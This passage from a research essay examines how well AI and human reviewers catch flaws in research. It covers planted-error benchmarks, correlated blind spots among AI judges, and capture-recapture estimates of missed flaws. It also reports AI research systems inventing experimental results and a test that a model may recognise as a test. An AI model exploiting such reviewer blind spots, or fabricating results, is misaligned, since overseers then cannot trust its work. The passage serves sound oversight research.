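The second problem is that the instructions closely match the planted errors. Zubeldia and colleagues planted sweeping generalisations, references to evidence that is not in the paper, percentages that do not add up to 100, and abstracts that disagree with the text, and the instructions cover all four. The same team wrote the instructions and chose the errors, although it did not tune the instructions to these papers and many of the checks are standard. A red team that faces an unfamiliar kind of mistake, such as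 a telltale folder name, has no instructions describing what to look for.

The results by severity also hint at this limit. Among general problems, reviewers caught subtle errors more often than clear ones (53.5% versus 41.0% in astrophysics, and 71.1% versus 45.2% in machine learning). This is because a subtle general problem was often a typing error, while a clear one might be a conflict between the methods and the results, which matters much more in safety research.

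### A structured reviewer against a single prompt

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, ran a similar test on papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and machine learning. One AI model planted the errors and another filtered out unsuitable ones. The researchers compared two ways of using the same model as a reviewer: a single prompt asking it to review the whole paper, and OpenAIReview, which has it read one passage at a time. OpenAIReview checks each passage against its neighbours and a running summary of the definitions and claims so far, so it can detect when a symbol on page nine contradicts its definition on page two.

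On 24 papers, GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors with a single prompt and 71.6% as part of OpenAIReview, a structured review. The structured review therefore caught at least 29% of the errors that the single prompt missed. All six models tested caught more errors with structured review, by 12 to 25 percentage points. GPT-5.5 gained the fewest points because it had the fewest errors left to find. But the minimum share of missed errors that structured review caught ranged from about 20% to 36% across the models, with GPT-5.5 in the middle. Structured review may therefore remain useful as models improve.

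With GPT-5.5, the structure helped most with flawed experiments, where detection rose from 67.0% to 85.2%, and with false claims, where it rose from 67.0% to 83.3%. It hardly helped with small changes to formulas, where detection rose from 45.8% to 47.3%, probably because a reviewer can spot those without remembering the rest of the paper. On mathematics papers, the single prompt did better than the structure, at 79.3% against 62.1%.

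For faulty reasoning in proofs, the study's introduction reports a rise in detection from 36.8% to 68.4%, but the detailed results show a rise from 60.0% to 70.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 38.1% to 54.4% for the four smaller models on the full set of papers. The GPT-5.5 figures and their margins of error are consistent with a sample of only 20 reasoning errors in two papers, which would make the improvement just two more errors found. An improvement is plausible, but its size is too uncertain to plan around.

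Effort was unequal here too. In another part of the study, reviewing the same set of papers cost $177 with OpenAIReview and $27 with the single prompt. When both used GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview also made about three times as many comments as the single prompt on the weaker papers. Two other reviewing systems, 'coarse and Reviewer3, report only a short list of priorities, and they generally caught fewer planted errors than the single prompt. A short list may suit an author who wants the five most useful suggestions, but a red team should not limit its list this way, because it could leave out a flaw that ruins the next round.

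### How many of the extra findings are wrong

A reviewer could find more errors by flagging everything, so Zubeldia and colleagues measured false-positive rates by having the reviewers examine the 30 clean copies. The original papers may contain real errors, so AI judges and automated checks assessed each objection to a clean copy. Apart from two small specialised models, every reviewer in the main comparison had a false-positive rate below 9% in astrophysics, and most stayed below 10% in machine learning. The full instructions lowered Claude Code's rate in both fields, so it did not find more errors simply by becoming less careful.

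Mathematical objections were less reliable than general ones. Among the stronger reviewers, 30% of mathematical objections were clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. Mathematical objections made up half of all the false positives. Still, if a missed flaw wastes twenty days and a false alarm wastes one, as in the earlier example, even an objection with a one-in-three chance of being right is well worth reporting. Someone who can rerun the calculation should check it before the author changes anything.

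A false-positive rate can rise even when the number of false objections falls. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections with the one-sentence request, 12 of them false (9.2%), and 69 with the full instructions, 9 of them false (13.0%). The rate rose because the model made fewer general comments, which are rarely wrong. An organiser who wants to know how much of the arbiter's time a reviewer wastes should therefore look at the number of false objections as well as the rate.

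The false positive measurements are also less reliable than the detection measurements. The AI judges agreed closely on whether a review had found a planted error, because they could compare the review with a record of the change. They agreed much less on whether an objection to a clean paper was valid. The tool that checked the mathematical objections was part of Skepthical, one of the systems under test.

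Other studies suggest higher rates of mistaken criticism. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The top-rated human reviewer's points were correct 92.3% of the time on average, and those of three AI reviewers were 6 to 10 percentage points less likely to be correct. But the AI reviewers raised more significant issues. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents to a survey about a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26 thought AI reviews were better than human ones at identifying technical errors but somewhat more likely to contain errors themselves.

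Nguyen and colleagues also looked at how people who used OpenAIReview on the web voted on its comments. Only 2.5% of the 27,587 comments received a vote, with 407 likes and 283 dislikes. An AI judge sorted the disliked comments by probable reason, and classed 109 as false positives, 49 as trivial and 43 as unreasonable demands for more detail. These three groups account for 71% of the dislikes, though the voters may not be typical.

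The author had dismissed another 63 disliked comments that the same judge considered correct, though some were minor. Training a reviewer to avoid dislikes would therefore discourage some valid criticism along with the false alarms. This is another reason to reward a red team for what an arbiter confirms rather than for what authors like.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Real research can contain mistakes that no experimenter would think of planting. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) gave six automated research systems descriptions of eight award-winning machine-learning papers and asked for complete manuscripts. Automated reviewers accepted 10 of the 37 manuscripts that were long enough for review. Experienced human researchers then reviewed those ten, with three reviewers per paper. They knew that AI systems had written the papers, and they were asked on the review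 form whether they had noticed any hallucinations.

The human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations. The study's abstract applies this figure to accepted submissions, but the detailed results give it as a share of individual evaluations. One system's only accepted paper still had blank placeholders for the dataset name and the metrics in its experimental section. All three human reviewers gave it the lowest possible rating.

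The human reviewers probably missed some fabrications as well. CycleResearcher, one of the six systems, only writes text and cannot run experiments, so it must have invented any experimental results in its papers. Yet reviewers noticed fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of the evaluations of its papers, the lowest share of any system. It wrote more fluently than the other systems, which may have made the fabrications harder to notice. A red team with the logs could have seen immediately that the system had run no experiments.

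The six systems mostly used models from the time of GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the study provides little evidence about how often current AI authors invent results. It also compares automated reviewers with human reviewers, rather than ordinary review with adversarial review. The human reviewers expected AI-written work and were asked about hallucinations, which may have made them more suspicious, but no other group reviewed the papers without those prompts.

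*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. About five students reviewed each project, with access to its code, and an instructor checked and combined their criticisms. The students earned marks for identifying weaknesses, which gave them some of the incentive a red team has. Lee and colleagues compared these reviews with reports by four versions of Claude Code, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

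One version had no special instructions. The other three used a checklist of good statistical practice. One of these also had notes on common errors from the course, and another wrote itself further instructions as it worked. The last audited its own draft, then challenged each criticism and kept only those that survived.

On average, the plain version matched 32.3% of the issues that people had raised in each project. The version with a checklist matched 36.3%, the one with extra material 34.2%, and the one with a challenge step 32.5%. These differences could easily be due to chance. In Zubeldia and colleagues' machine-learning papers, however, a short checklist nearly doubled the share of planted errors that Claude Code detected.

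The instructions changed what the agents noticed. In about 13 of the 16 projects from 2021, the version with the checklist and course notes objected that the students had not compared their model with a simpler one. The plain version never made this objection a major finding. But in another project, only the plain version, and none of the three versions with a checklist, noticed that the students had changed the code for a model of disease spread without rebuilding the model. The "new" model was almost certainly the old one with different numbers, so the project's main comparison was invalid.

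The two sets of results are compatible. A checklist helps a great deal when it names the kinds of errors that are present, as it did with the planted errors. When nobody has chosen the errors in advance, it may only shift the reviewer's attention from some flaws to others. It would make sense for at least one reviewer in a red-team round to work without the checklist.

The overlap figures don't show that the challenge step also shortened the list of findings. The agent with that step reported 800 findings, against 1,070 for the plain version, but slightly more of them matched a human criticism, 180 against 175. An arbiter therefore had a quarter less to read, with no loss of overlap. The step tested the reviewer's own objections rather than the students' work, which may be why it shortened the list but barely changed the number of matches.

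The agents also found many problems that the human reviewers had not raised. In one epidemic model, people were supposed to lose immunity at a rate that depended on how many had recovered, but the code used the number infected. All four agents caught this error, which no human reviewer had noticed. Lee and colleagues confirmed several such cases but did not check every finding, so the study gives no detection rate or false-positive rate.

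All four agents missed 271 of the issues that people had raised. Most of these concerned the interpretation of a result, the coherence of an argument or the presentation. In one project, for example, the students thought a flat curve meant that their fitting procedure had failed, when it more likely meant that the data could not determine the quantity in question. They had calculated correctly but misinterpreted the result. Safety assessments depend heavily on this kind of interpretation.

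### Instructions compared with an adversarial assignment

None of these studies isolates the effect of asking a reviewer to prove the work wrong. Reviewers with a checklist know where to look, but an adversarial assignment defines success as finding a flaw, which gives them a reason to keep looking when they have found nothing and to pursue weak suspicions. The AI reviewers in the two benchmarks were not rewarded for finding errors, whichever instructions they had. An adversarial assignment could add to the benefit of a checklist, add nothing for a model that already follows every instruction, or mainly produce more false alarms.

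Planted errors also differ from the flaws that matter most here. To make sure each change was a real error, Nguyen and colleagues kept it only if something in the paper contradicted it or the altered passage was plainly bad practice by itself. Even so, when one of them checked a sample of 40, only 33 were clearly valid errors. Zubeldia and colleagues likewise used errors that a reviewer could locate in the text, and left out missing controls, inadequate experiments and questions of interpretation. In the invented honesty test, nothing in the paper contradicts the 82% score, so to find the flaw a reviewer would have to think of rerunning the test under another folder name.

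AI systems planted the errors in both benchmarks and may have favoured the kinds that AI reviewers notice. If so, the detection rates overstate how often reviewers would catch real mistakes. The papers were also not safety research, except perhaps for some of the machine-learning papers. The studies give good reason to expect that a structured search will find many checkable errors that a casual one misses, but they do not show how many flaws an adversarial review would find in a safety argument.

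### An experiment that would give the number

Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which a red team hides errors in a body of papers for others to find. It could measure how many flaws adversarial review finds that ordinary review misses. Because the exercise uses a body of papers rather than a single one, the organisers could plant flaws that only appear when someone combines the results, such as ten supposedly independent papers all assuming the same theory.

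To measure the value of adversarial review, the organisers could randomly divide the searchers into four groups:

| | Simple request to review | Detailed checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assignment | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Assignment and reward for proving the work wrong | Group 3 | Group 4 |

All four groups would get the same files, hours and base pay. Comparing groups 3 and 4 with groups 1 and 2 would show what the adversarial assignment and reward add. Comparing the groups that have the checklist with those that don't would show what the checklist adds. Rewards for groups 3 and 4 should depend on the rulings of an arbiter who doesn't know which group a finding came from. Some papers should contain no planted errors, so that the organisers can compare false alarms across the groups.

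The trial would need about 80 reviews of altered papers if ordinary reviewers catch 30% of the errors and adversarial ones catch 45%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 160 opportunities to catch an error under each of the two assignments. Twenty altered papers with four errors each would provide enough if one person from each of the four groups reviewed every paper. At about 12 hours per review, as in the Red Team Challenge, these reviews would take about 960 hours, or half a year of full-time work for one person. A real trial should be somewhat larger because human reviewers vary in skill and diligence, and reviewing the clean papers would take additional time.

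A version with AI reviewers would be far cheaper. Zubeldia and colleagues spent about $520 in logged model charges on the astrophysics half of their benchmark, including the judging. The organisers could give every reviewer the same computing budget, and reviewers with simple instructions could use what remains for further readings. Preparing the papers would probably be the main expense. Someone has to alter the code and logs to match each planted error, and the arbiter has to confirm before the trial that it is an error. Confirming this is hardest for mistakes of judgement, which experts may disagree about.

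The same papers could also test for drift. The organisers could plant a flaw in a round-one paper and leave the round-two paper that relies on it otherwise sound. They would then ask the four groups to review only the second paper, with the first available in the files. Reviewers who checked only the second paper would miss the flaw. Comparing the share of each group that opened the first paper and found the flaw would show how much an adversarial assignment helps people question work that previous reviewers had approved.

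## Flaws that every reviewer misses

A second reviewer is useful for catching errors that the first one missed, but the second reviewer's overall detection rate is a poor guide to how many of those they will catch. If two reviewers each catch 60 of a paper's 100 errors, together they could catch anywhere from 60 to 100.

| How the two sets of catches relate | Both catch | Only one catches | Neither catches | Total caught |
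|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% |
| Partly alike (correlation 0.5) | 48 | 24 | 28 | 72% |
| Independent | 36 | 48 | 16 | 84% |
| As different as possible | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100% |

A weaker reviewer can be the better choice for a second review. If the first reviewer catches 60 errors, a second who catches 30 different ones raises the total to 90, while one who catches the same 60 adds nothing.

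### A hundred errors in ten psychology papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, measured how much different AI reviewers add to each other. He planted ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers, using a list of 62 kinds of error, from faulty statistics to doubtful measures. The models caught the first set too easily, so he made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting text instead of altering it. For example, he removed the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

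Eleven systems reviewed the papers: nine set-ups of Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and two commercial services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. The best, GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, caught 71 errors, and the worst, Reviewer3, caught 30. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and all the systems together caught 93, so the others found 22 of the 29 errors that the best one missed. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times each, and the repeats found nothing new. Settings that make a model's answers more random might have helped, but he did not try them.

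Refine.ink caught only 57 errors, but it caught more errors that the best model had missed than any other system did. It cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

Pooling also gives the arbiter more work. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, including repeats, while the best system alone made 512. Litvak did not measure false positives, so nobody knows how many of those comments were correct.

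The seven errors that no system caught are far more than chance would produce. If the systems had missed errors independently, all eleven would have missed a given error about once in 6,500 times, based on their individual rates. Nguyen and colleagues also found more uncaught errors than independence would predict. Their best model caught 71.6% of the planted errors, and all six together caught 83.3%. If the models had missed errors independently, less than 1% would have gone uncaught instead of 16.7%.

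Some of these remaining errors may be harmless changes, which reviewers can't be blamed for ignoring. Not every change that Nguyen's team planted was clearly a mistake, and Litvak did not check all 100 of his by hand.

Running a reviewer again seems to help in some settings but not in others. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes SPOT, a test with 91 real errors from 83 published papers, in which no model found more than 21.1% of the errors and models rarely found the same one twice. These misses are partly luck, so another run may catch the errors. Litvak's models, however, missed the same errors each time. An organiser can find out which case applies by running a reviewer twice, and should switch to a different reviewer if the second run adds nothing.

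### Errors of omission

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. In the one example he gives, the researchers had originally stated whether they registered their plans in advance, and that they reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. If there is no real effect and each of 20 independent analyses has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing statements.

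Litvak connects the result with AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models had to identify the parts removed from a document. The models did badly even when they had both the original and the shortened version, while a reviewer has only the shortened one.

A wrong number often conflicts with something elsewhere in the paper, so a reviewer can find it by comparing passages. A deletion may leave the remaining text consistent, so a reviewer needs an idea of what a complete study would contain to notice the gap.

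A red team can catch an omission more easily when the missing item is recorded somewhere else. If a team tries forty training methods and reports only the best one, a red team with the workflow artifacts can count the other thirty-nine in the logs. But a control that nobody ran doesn't appear in any file. In the invented honesty test, the missing control was a run with a neutral folder name, and even complete logs would not have shown that it was missing.

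A checklist of what should be present could help with both kinds of omission, because it replaces a vague search for gaps with definite questions. For the honesty test, it might ask:

- How many versions of the test did the authors try, and why did they keep this one?
- Which runs did they leave out?
- Does the score change when file names and other incidental details change?
- What score does a model get if it is known to be dishonest?

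For each question, the reviewer would have to cite the place that answers it or write "not found". No published trial seems to have measured whether such a list helps reviewers catch omissions. Zubeldia and colleagues tested a short checklist that raised detection rates, often along with false positives. However, it covered kinds of error visible in the text.

False alarms are a particular risk here because AI reviewers already tend to report things as missing when they are not. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found this complaint in 37 comments by scientists who assessed AI reviews, and attributes such mistakes to the way AI reviewers condense what they have read when working through many files. For example, one AI reviewer objected that a study of future air pollution in China had ignored a known bias in climate models, although the paper devoted an equation and several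 lines to correcting it. A second reviewer could search the files again for every item marked "not found" before the author has to answer.

The most common complaint, in 54 comments, was that AI reviewers did not know what a field considers normal. One AI reviewer asked a particle physics team to publish fitting details that researchers at CERN usually keep within the collaboration. People who know the field should therefore help write the checklist. But a field's habits can also cause a shared blind spot, so a checklist based only on those habits will have the same gaps. Before opening the paper, one reviewer could instead read the claim alone and write down what evidence it would need. This is untested, but it might produce questions that nobody thought to put on the checklist.

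### How alike AI reviewers are

Pooling reviews helps more when the reviewers differ, and AI reviews resemble each other more than human ones do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper, with the two criticisms in each pair coming from different reviewers. Both made the same point about the same part of the paper in 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers, 3.4% of pairs from two humans, and 5.1% of pairs from a human and an AI.

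The AI reviews are much more alike than the human reviews, but the measure exaggerates the gap. AI reviews contained about four criticisms and human reviews about nine, and shorter lists have fewer possible pairs. By rough arithmetic, two AI reviews with four criticisms each have between three and four matching pairs, while two human reviews with nine each have between two and three.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* by comparing the text of reviews. Across 60 conference papers, AI agents' reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. Part of the AI reviews' greater similarity is repeated phrasing, such as "how does the method handle", which appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers.

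Two reviewers can write similar reviews without missing the same flaws, because good reviewers should both report the most serious problem. Planted errors give a better test because they show what each reviewer missed. Zubeldia and colleagues used theirs to compare six set-ups on the astrophysics papers. The correlations between the sets of errors caught ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 0 means no more overlap than the detection rates alone would produce. The two most similar set-ups were the general-purpose models with a one-sentence request and a public reviewing service from Stanford.

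Skepthical and Claude Code with full instructions were among the best reviewers, and the correlation between them was only 0.27. For numerical and citation errors it was about 0.04, so their results were practically independent. They caught 80.0% and 91.1% of the numerical errors, respectively, so together they would have caught about 98%. Both had the same operating instructions, but Skepthical sends each kind of check to a separate component that has to run, while Claude Code decides which programs to write. Reviewers with the same instructions can evidently complement each other when they work differently.

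### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined how similarity changes with capability. Simple agreement would be misleading, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions. They therefore measured agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

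Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, matching each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. They measured agreement with κ, which counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, so a high κ means that models tend to make the same mistakes. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. If the same is true when AIs judge research, a red team that resembles the author will be too lenient, in addition to missing the same flaws the author misses.

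Later measurements on newer models point the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

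n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with an error correlation of ρ = 0.56 are equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different developers hardly helped, since leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

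Some of the similarity may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make accurate models all appear wrong on the same questions. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause, but the pattern also appears in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three developers' models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models tended to be wrong on the same estimation questions and in the same direction, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

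These results seem to conflict with the large gains that Litvak and Nguyen's team got from pooling. Pooling probably helped there because a reviewer has to notice a problem before judging it, and models notice different things in a long paper. When all the models get the same short question, only their knowledge and judgement can differ, and those seem much more alike. Using several models should therefore help more with finding suspicious passages than with deciding whether a test measures honesty.

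A red team should not vote on which findings to report, because the majority may reject the one reviewer who is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The red team should instead send every well-supported finding to an arbiter. The arbiter still has to recognise the correct minority view, which will be difficult if it is a model with the same misconception as the majority.

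### Choosing the next reviewer

A model from another family adds most when the first review looked for errors that someone can check in the text, but how much it adds varies widely between models. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.5 commented on 6.36 paragraphs per paper that no other model mentioned, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 0.73. To choose a model, an organiser can give each candidate the planted errors that the current team missed and count how many it catches. A small or specialised model may catch the most despite a low overall score.

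Mechanical checks are best for flaws that people and models miss because they do not check everything. A program can compare the number of runs in the logs with the number in the paper, or recalculate every figure in a table, but it has to cover every item. When Zubeldia and colleagues examined Skepthical's citation and numerical checks, the main reason for a miss was that the system had never selected the statement for checking.

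A mechanical check can also supply some missing controls. A program could rerun the honesty test while changing one incidental detail at a time, such as the folder name, the order of the tasks or the date. This would reveal the 12-point drop even if nobody suspected the folder name. Each change requires another run, so the method suits quick tests better than long training runs. The program will also only change details that someone thought to include.

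People contribute most on questions about the work as a whole. Nguyen and colleagues compared the comments of three AI systems with human reviews of 70 conference papers. Humans wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those on matters such as novelty and scope, and they raised about nine such concerns per paper that no AI system mentioned. Many of these would not count as flaws in a red-team round, where novelty hardly matters, but the same group includes concerns about whether a study addresses the right problem.

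None of these studies tested reviewers from outside the field. They could help because authors and specialist reviewers have often learned the same assumptions. A psychologist, for example, is used to participants who guess the purpose of an experiment, and might ask early whether a model can tell that it is taking an honesty test. Outsiders will also object to things that specialists have good reasons for, which takes up the arbiter's time. An outside reviewer is most worthwhile in the first round, before later work depends on the premise, or when every specialist has approved a claim that no experiment has tested directly.

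### Estimating how many flaws are left

Researchers can also use the overlap between two reviewers' findings to estimate how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If the second reviewer's 10 flaws are half of the total, there are 20:

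12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so an estimated 4 remain. Luck can change this estimate a lot because the numbers are so small. If they had 7 flaws in common, the estimate would be about 2, and with 5 in common it would be 7.

The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Shared blind spots break both assumptions and make the estimate too low. If the work contained ten more flaws that neither reviewer could see, the three numbers in the formula would be the same, so the estimate would still be 4 remaining flaws when there were 14.

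Flaws that are merely hard to find can also cause this problem. Suppose two reviewers check a paper with 10 easy flaws, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 15% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 12 flaws, and about 8.6 of these are found by both, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 17 flaws, which would leave one or two unfound, but nearly 15 of the 30 are still unfound.

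The estimate is worst when both reviews are runs of the same model. Litvak's repeat runs found no new errors, so two runs of the best system would have found the same 71 errors. The formula would then estimate a total of 71 × 71 / 71 = 71 errors, implying that none were left, when 29 actually remained.

Even when two reviewers are very different, capture-recapture can greatly underestimate how many errors both missed. Skepthical and Claude Code with full instructions caught 125 and 108 of the 177 astrophysics errors. Their correlation implies that about 87 of these were the same, so between them they found about 146. Capture-recapture estimates a total of 155, which would mean they missed 9, but they missed about 31.

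Software engineers have tried capture-recapture on inspections, in which several people read a program or a design document for defects. They used it to judge whether enough defects remained to justify a second inspection. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates and proposed a correction based on experience. According to *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*, the method sometimes produces extreme errors in either direction.

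Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, called the jackknife. In its simplest form, with k reviewers, it estimates the total as

flaws found + (k − 1)/k × flaws that only one reviewer found

In the first example, 10 of the 16 flaws were found by only one reviewer, so the jackknife estimate is 16 + 5 = 21. For the astrophysics errors, it gives about 176, close to the true 177. That is a single case, and the jackknife is less accurate in the example with easy and hard flaws, where it estimates 19 instead of 30. No version of the estimate can count flaws that reviewers have no chance of finding.

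Briand and colleagues also tried to correct new estimates using the errors of past ones, but found theoretical problems with this, which their data confirmed. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a later review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife version but that there was too little experience of using it in practice.

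Rough estimates can still support a decision. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* tested the method on naturally occurring defects in students' requirements documents for real projects. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they were still useful for judging whether a document needed another inspection. The organiser of a red-team round could treat a high estimate as a reason to continue, but a low estimate is a much weaker reason to stop, because shared blind spots also produce low estimates.

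The reviewers must also cover the same material. If each attacks a different claim, as a red-team round usually requires, their findings will rarely overlap and the estimate will be far too high. An organiser who wants an estimate could assign the most important claim to four reviewers who work separately, preferably with different methods, and divide the other claims among them as usual.

By planting errors, researchers can estimate how many flaws of each kind reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers catch 8 of 10 planted wrong numbers but only 2 of 10 planted omissions, and also report 8 real wrong numbers and 2 real omissions. Dividing the real findings by the detection rates gives an estimated 10 flaws of each kind, so reviewers missed about 2 wrong numbers and 8 omissions. Litvak suggests a similar correction for estimating how common different errors are in published papers. He points out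 that it fails for any kind of error that no reviewer catches, because the number of findings and the detection rate are both zero.
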